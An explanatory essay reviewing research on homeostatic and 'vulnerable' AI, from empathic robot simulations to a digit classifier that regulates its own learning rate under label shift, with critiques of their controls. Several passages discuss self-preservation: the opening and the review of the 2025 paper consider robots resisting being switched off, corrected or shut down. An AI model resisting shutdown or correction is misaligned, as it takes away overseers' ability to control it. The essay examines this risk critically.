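A robot built to preserve itself may resist being switched off. The SelfAwarePatterns blogger had taken comfort in AI's lack of a survival instinct, and thought that giving it one would make possible the dangers people fear. The blogger also worried that if the robots could suffer, people would be creating "a race of slaves". Man and Damasio's caution about inner experience eases this second worry only to the extent that their machines lack feelings.

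They argued that such robots need not be a threat to people, "provided" that the robots could know the feelings of others as well as their own. They offered two rules for robots: feel good, and feel empathy. ScienceAlert took them to mean that robots would get better at empathy as they got better at feeling. Their wording makes safety depend on empathy, which somebody would have to find a way to give robots.

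Man returned to the problem with nine co-authors, including Damasio and Kaplan, in *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente et al., 2023), published in *Science Robotics*. They argued that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses. A machine with only those skills would resemble a sociopath, who can read other people's distress without caring about it. They therefore called for AI that is itself vulnerable and "fully empathic".

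Yoshida and Man tested part of this in simulation the following year. Man gave Feeling Machines LLC as an affiliation and had a new grant for the work from the Foresight Institute. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Each agent has a drive, D, which measures how far its internal state is from where it should be, and earns a reward when D falls:

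reward = β × (D before − D after)

The constant β scales the reward. An agent whose energy is 40 points too low has a drive of 40. If a meal reduces the drive to 30, the reward is 10β.

The first experiment imitated research on capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. At each step, an agent with high energy has a one in ten chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it eats. The run ends if either agent stays at low energy for ten steps. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor. In two of them, they added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own, so the possessor's drive also rose when its partner was hungry.

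| Version | Possessor observes partner's energy | Partner's drive counts towards its own | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, needed or not |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner was low |

Both agents survived for long only in the last two versions. The result was the same when the agent with the food had to carry it along a row of squares, and when both agents could move in an open field and a starving one had to wait for the other to bring food.

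The experiment supports the 2023 paper's claim that recognising need is not enough. But Yoshida and Man had written concern for the partner into the possessor's goal, so it is not surprising that the possessor acted on it. The reward formula may also explain why the self-interested versions failed, even though the partner's starvation ended the run for both. Ignoring the discount that reinforcement learning applies to later rewards, the total reward for a run is β times the fall in drive from start to finish. A longer life earns nothing extra, so a self-interested possessor had little reason to keep its partner alive.

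The simulation also never made an agent choose between its own survival and its partner's, and passing food did the possessor very little harm. An agent of this kind might well put itself first if it had to choose, since its partner's drive counted only half as much as its own.

In their 2025 paper, Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that concern for others could also develop without anyone adding it. They propose agents that maximise "empowerment", meaning that they try to keep as many future options open as possible. An agent in a dangerous world has more options if its partners are capable, so it has a reason to keep them capable and may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. The paper cites experiments with a simulated agent and its pet. When the designers included the pet's states among those the agent tracked, the agent gave up some of its own freedom of action to let the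 pet move more.

That gives a machine a reason to help others for as long as they are useful to it. It offers less protection to people who depend on the machine but are no longer useful to it, such as the elderly patients the paper mentions as future recipients of robot care.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares some of our priorities. They also expect that an agent that has experienced irreversible loss would avoid drastic actions. But permanent shutdown is an irreversible loss for the agent, so the same caution could give it a reason to resist.

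## A neural network that regulates its own learning

In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Neven applied the idea of a vulnerable machine from the 2019 proposal to a small image classifier. The classifier's surroundings can harm its learning rate, the size of the step by which a neural network changes its weights after each example. Man and Damasio had sketched the design in *Truth or Consequences*, a two-page paper for the 2020 Artificial Life conference. *Need is All You Need* developed the design and reported experiments.

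Man and colleagues compare the network to someone who must learn to tell cups of coffee from cups of beer, and who sometimes needs to drink one to regulate their alertness. The network's drinks are pictures of handwritten digits, some of which speed up its learning while others slow it down. If it learns too slowly, it keeps using outdated labels, and if it learns too fast, it changes too much with each new example and loses what it knew.

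### Concept shift

The experiments tested the network under concept shift, a change over time in which label goes with which data, while the data themselves stay the same. If *x* is an image and *y* its label, concept shift means that

P_train(y | x) ≠ P_test(y | x), while P_train(x) = P_test(x)

The probability of a label, given an image, differs between training and testing, but the images come from the same distribution. Man and colleagues give the example of people who responded to travel advertisements until the start of a pandemic, when they suddenly became better customers for home furnishings.

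To create a shift, they picked two of the ten digits at random and swapped their labels throughout the data. After a swap of "zero" and "nine", every picture of a 0 is labeled "nine" and every picture of a 9 is labeled "zero". Labels 0 to 4 lower the learning rate and 5 to 9 raise it, so this swap also reverses the effect of these pictures on the learning rate. Of the 45 possible pairs of digits, 25 have one digit from each group and cause this reversal. The other 20 pairs, such as "zero" and "three", are within a group, so swapping them changes only the labels.

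Researchers usually try to stop neural networks from forgetting. For example, a method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017 preserves a network's performance on old tasks by slowing learning in the neurons that matter most to those tasks. After a swap, though, the old association is wrong and the network has to unlearn it.

### How the network chooses a learning rate

At intervals during training, the network can either "ingest" the digit it has just classified, which changes its learning rate, or reject the digit and keep its current rate. It simulates both options, tests the two resulting versions of itself on 100 recent labeled images stored in memory, and keeps the version that performs better.

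Suppose the learning rate is 0.005 and the network classifies an image as a seven. Ingesting the seven would raise the rate by 0.0005, to 0.0055. The difference has no effect until the network changes its weights, which in the simplest form of training follows the rule

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A weight's gradient measures how much the network's error would grow if that weight increased. If the gradient is 2, the network would lower the weight by 0.011 at the higher learning rate of 0.0055 and by 0.010 at the lower rate of 0.005. Similar small differences in thousands of other weights produce two slightly different networks. If the one with the higher rate does better on the 100 stored images, the network ingests the seven and continues at 0.0055. If its next decision is about a two, it must choose between staying at 0.0055 and going back to 0.005.

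Recognising digits helps the network set a good learning rate, which in turn helps it recognise digits. Man and colleagues call this a "strange loop", a phrase from Douglas Hofstadter.

### Results in stable and changing conditions

Man and colleagues compared this homeostatic learner with two other networks, one with a constant learning rate and one whose rate drifted at random. All three had two hidden layers, of 80 and 60 units, and started with a learning rate of 0.005. The researchers used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and averaged the results over 20 repeats.

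When the labels never changed, the constant-rate network was the most accurate. The homeostatic learner was slightly less accurate, and remained so up to about 10 label swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images). At 500 swaps per epoch, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, one in ten, while the homeostatic learner kept improving. The randomly drifting network did badly and its results varied widely between repeats.

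A single swap affects only two of the ten digits, so a network that had learned the old labels perfectly would still get about 80 per cent right. The constant-rate network's accuracy fell much further because the swaps accumulated faster than it could relearn the labels.

The homeostatic learner also settled at different learning rates depending on how often the labels changed. At 500 label swaps per epoch, its rate climbed and then levelled off. The random network's rate drifted upwards regardless of the number of swaps.

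In another test, the researchers alternated calm periods with "stormy" ones in which swaps were frequent. One schedule switched abruptly between the two, and another changed more gradually. The homeostatic learner had the best average accuracy and recovered quickly when a storm began. The constant-rate network did very badly during storms and returned to normal afterwards.

However, the homeostatic learner raised its rate in stormy periods and then mostly failed to lower it in calm ones. Man and colleagues suggest that this explains its relatively poor accuracy in later calm periods. They do not say why the rate stayed high, but the steps may have been too small. At a rate of 0.05, a cut of 0.0005 is a change of only one per cent, and a test on 100 images may not detect any benefit. The network regulated its rate well in only one direction, a serious fault in a system modelled on homeostasis,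 which requires correction in both.

### Do mistakes harm the network?

Man and colleagues argue that the network has "skin in the game" because misreading a digit can lead it to mispredict the digit's effect. A person who mistakes beer for coffee still gets the effect of beer. But in the paper's pseudocode, the predicted digit sets the change in learning rate, whatever the true digit is. If the network mistakes a two for a seven, the learning rate rises as it would for a seven. The network has just tested that change, so a misread digit never has an unexpected effect.

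A mistake would still matter slightly, because it could lead the network to test a higher learning rate when it needed a lower one. But the network can reject the change and wait for another digit. If the MATLAB program that produced the results follows the pseudocode, the network is much less vulnerable than the paper's argument requires. If the program uses the true digit instead, the network could test an increase but then receive a decrease, and its errors would harm it.

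### Need, or testing before changing?

The homeostatic learner differs from the constant-rate network in two ways. The objects it classifies affect its learning rate, and it tests each change before adopting it. The testing alone might account for the whole gain. An engineer could add similar testing to a network that has no needs, by having it try a slightly different learning rate now and then and keep whichever rate worked better on recent examples.

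The randomly drifting network cannot rule this out, because it does not select its changes by testing them. Its poor results suggest a network should choose its changes carefully, but do not show that they must come from the digits.

A better control would keep the memory and the test but use a coin toss instead of the digit to decide whether the network may raise or lower its learning rate. If this network did as well as the homeostatic learner at 500 swaps per epoch, need would have contributed nothing to the homeostatic learner's performance. It would probably do about as well, at least under the printed pseudocode, where misreading a digit does so little harm.

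The constant-rate network's learning rate stayed at 0.005 throughout, while the homeostatic learner could adjust its rate to suit the conditions. To test whether the constant-rate network performed worse only because its rate was too low, the researchers could have run a second control with a constant rate set at the level where the homeostatic learner settled.

*Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (Skriloff, 2026) gives some reason to expect that this would matter. Skriloff trained a network alternately on two sets of labels and found that its behaviour depended on two quantities: the fraction of labels on which the sets disagreed, and the learning rate multiplied by the time between switches. With time counted in images, the second quantity for Man's constant-rate network is 25 at 10 swaps per epoch and only 0.5 at 500. The comparison is rough, since Man's labels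 kept changing to new arrangements instead of alternating between two, but it suggests that a higher constant rate would have been a fairer baseline.

Self-regulation seems more useful when calm and stormy periods alternate, because no single learning rate suits both. But the homeostatic learner rarely lowered its rate after raising it, so after the first storms it must have behaved rather like a network with a high constant rate.

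### Small images and missing rivals

Both datasets consist of small, simple images, as Man and colleagues acknowledge. They also reused the same images in every epoch, so the network had to learn new labels but not new kinds of image. Outside the laboratory, the data often change along with the labels, as when an online shop adds new products while its customers' tastes change.

The researchers did not compare their network with Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the step for each weight according to running averages of past gradients. They argued that old gradients are out of date after a swap, so a method that accumulates them is inappropriate. That is a reason to expect Adam to do badly, but not to leave it out of the comparison, especially as its averages give less and less weight to older gradients. They also cite a 2021 attempt by Kobayashi to design an optimiser of this kind for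 changing conditions, which had mixed results against Adam. Without such a comparison, the results show only that the homeostatic learner beats one constant rate, which is not enough to establish that it is a good way to handle concept shift.

The self-regulating network also needs more computation. To make each decision, it evaluates two versions of itself on 100 stored images, while the constant-rate network gets no such extra use of its data. Giving the constant-rate network extra training on the same 100 images would have made the comparison more even.

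Man and colleagues thought their method could make recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, much better at following changes in mood, taste and fashion. They saw possible economic benefits but worried that such systems could also undermine people's sense of choosing for themselves. If someone tried to "escape the algorithm" by choosing something out of character, the system would soon adapt to that too. The results do not yet show that the method would improve a real recommender system, but the worry applies to any system that adapts this quickly.

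Man and colleagues end the abstract in the full text with the hope of improving "fluid intelligence", which is a lot to conclude from a small network that relearns ten labels. In the abstract on the website of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they leave out that phrase and claim only that vulnerability "can confer some benefits", which is closer to what they found.

### Is it reinforcement learning?

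Man and colleagues accept that their network, which picks the option with the better outcome, looks much like one that learns from reward, but they argue that the two are not the same. Their network regulates an internal parameter that controls its ability to make good decisions, including later decisions about that same parameter. They write that "the object of the game is simply to keep playing the game" and that the network does not maximise an arbitrary reward through a great deal of trial and error.

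Yoshida (2025) studied a homeostatic agent that senses its own energy and looks for food whose location occasionally changes. The agent loses 0.05 units of energy at every step and gains 0.12 when it eats, so it has to eat on about five steps in twelve to keep its energy steady. As in Yoshida and Man's simulation of empathy, its reward depends on its drive, which here is the square of the distance between its energy and a set point. Low energy is bad for this agent because of the reward formula, whereas a badly chosen learning rate in Man's network directly impairs the network's ability to learn, whether or not anyone gives it a score.

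This distinction is real but narrower than Man and colleagues suggest. Their network still chooses between options by its success on labelled images, a measure the researchers chose. They also don't describe any way for the network to fail permanently. A network with a poor learning rate performs badly, but it can recover as soon as it receives better digits.

Man and colleagues made a similar criticism of earlier work. Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* described simulated robots that moved towards lights. When the activity of a robot's artificial neuron went out of bounds, that neuron's connections became easier to change. Di Paolo evolved the robots to reach the lights while keeping their neurons within bounds, then swapped left and right in their vision to see whether they would adapt. Man and colleagues objected that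 the designer of such a system imposes homeostasis from outside, by choosing certain values and telling the system to maintain them. Yet they also decided that a seven should speed up learning and a two should slow it down, although nothing about the shape of a seven makes it good for a network.

### Later homeostatic networks

Other researchers have since taken up homeostasis as an alternative to the usual aim of machine learning, which is to maximize or minimize a score. Ran (2026), in *Learning Beyond Optimization*, proposes that a measure of internal stress should regulate how a system changes. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), who describe a hypothetical architecture in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, suggest that staying within bounds could serve as an open-ended goal, and that an agent pursuing it might come to model its surroundings without being trained to.

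*Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (Hakim, 2026) describes a network with four kinds of regulation, modelled on brain processes that take from milliseconds to hours. The fastest reduces the activity of overactive units by 5 per cent when at least two of four warning signs appear. A slower one multiplies the connection weights by 0.996 when activity has been too high and by 1.004 when it has been too low. Hakim reports better accuracy and faster recovery from disturbances on molecular, graph and image tasks. Unlike Man's learner, this network regulates its activity without depending on the objects it classifies, so the results are evidence that self-regulation helps a network, but not that having needs does.

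*Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025) describes a network with a problem much like the one Man's network had in calm periods. It learned to balance a pole on a moving cart by reducing its prediction errors and maintaining homeostasis, but became unstable if it kept learning. The researchers had to lock its parameters once it had succeeded, after which the locked networks balanced the pole in 82 per cent of trials on average. Locking works for a task that stays the same, but under concept shift a locked network would go on using the old labels.
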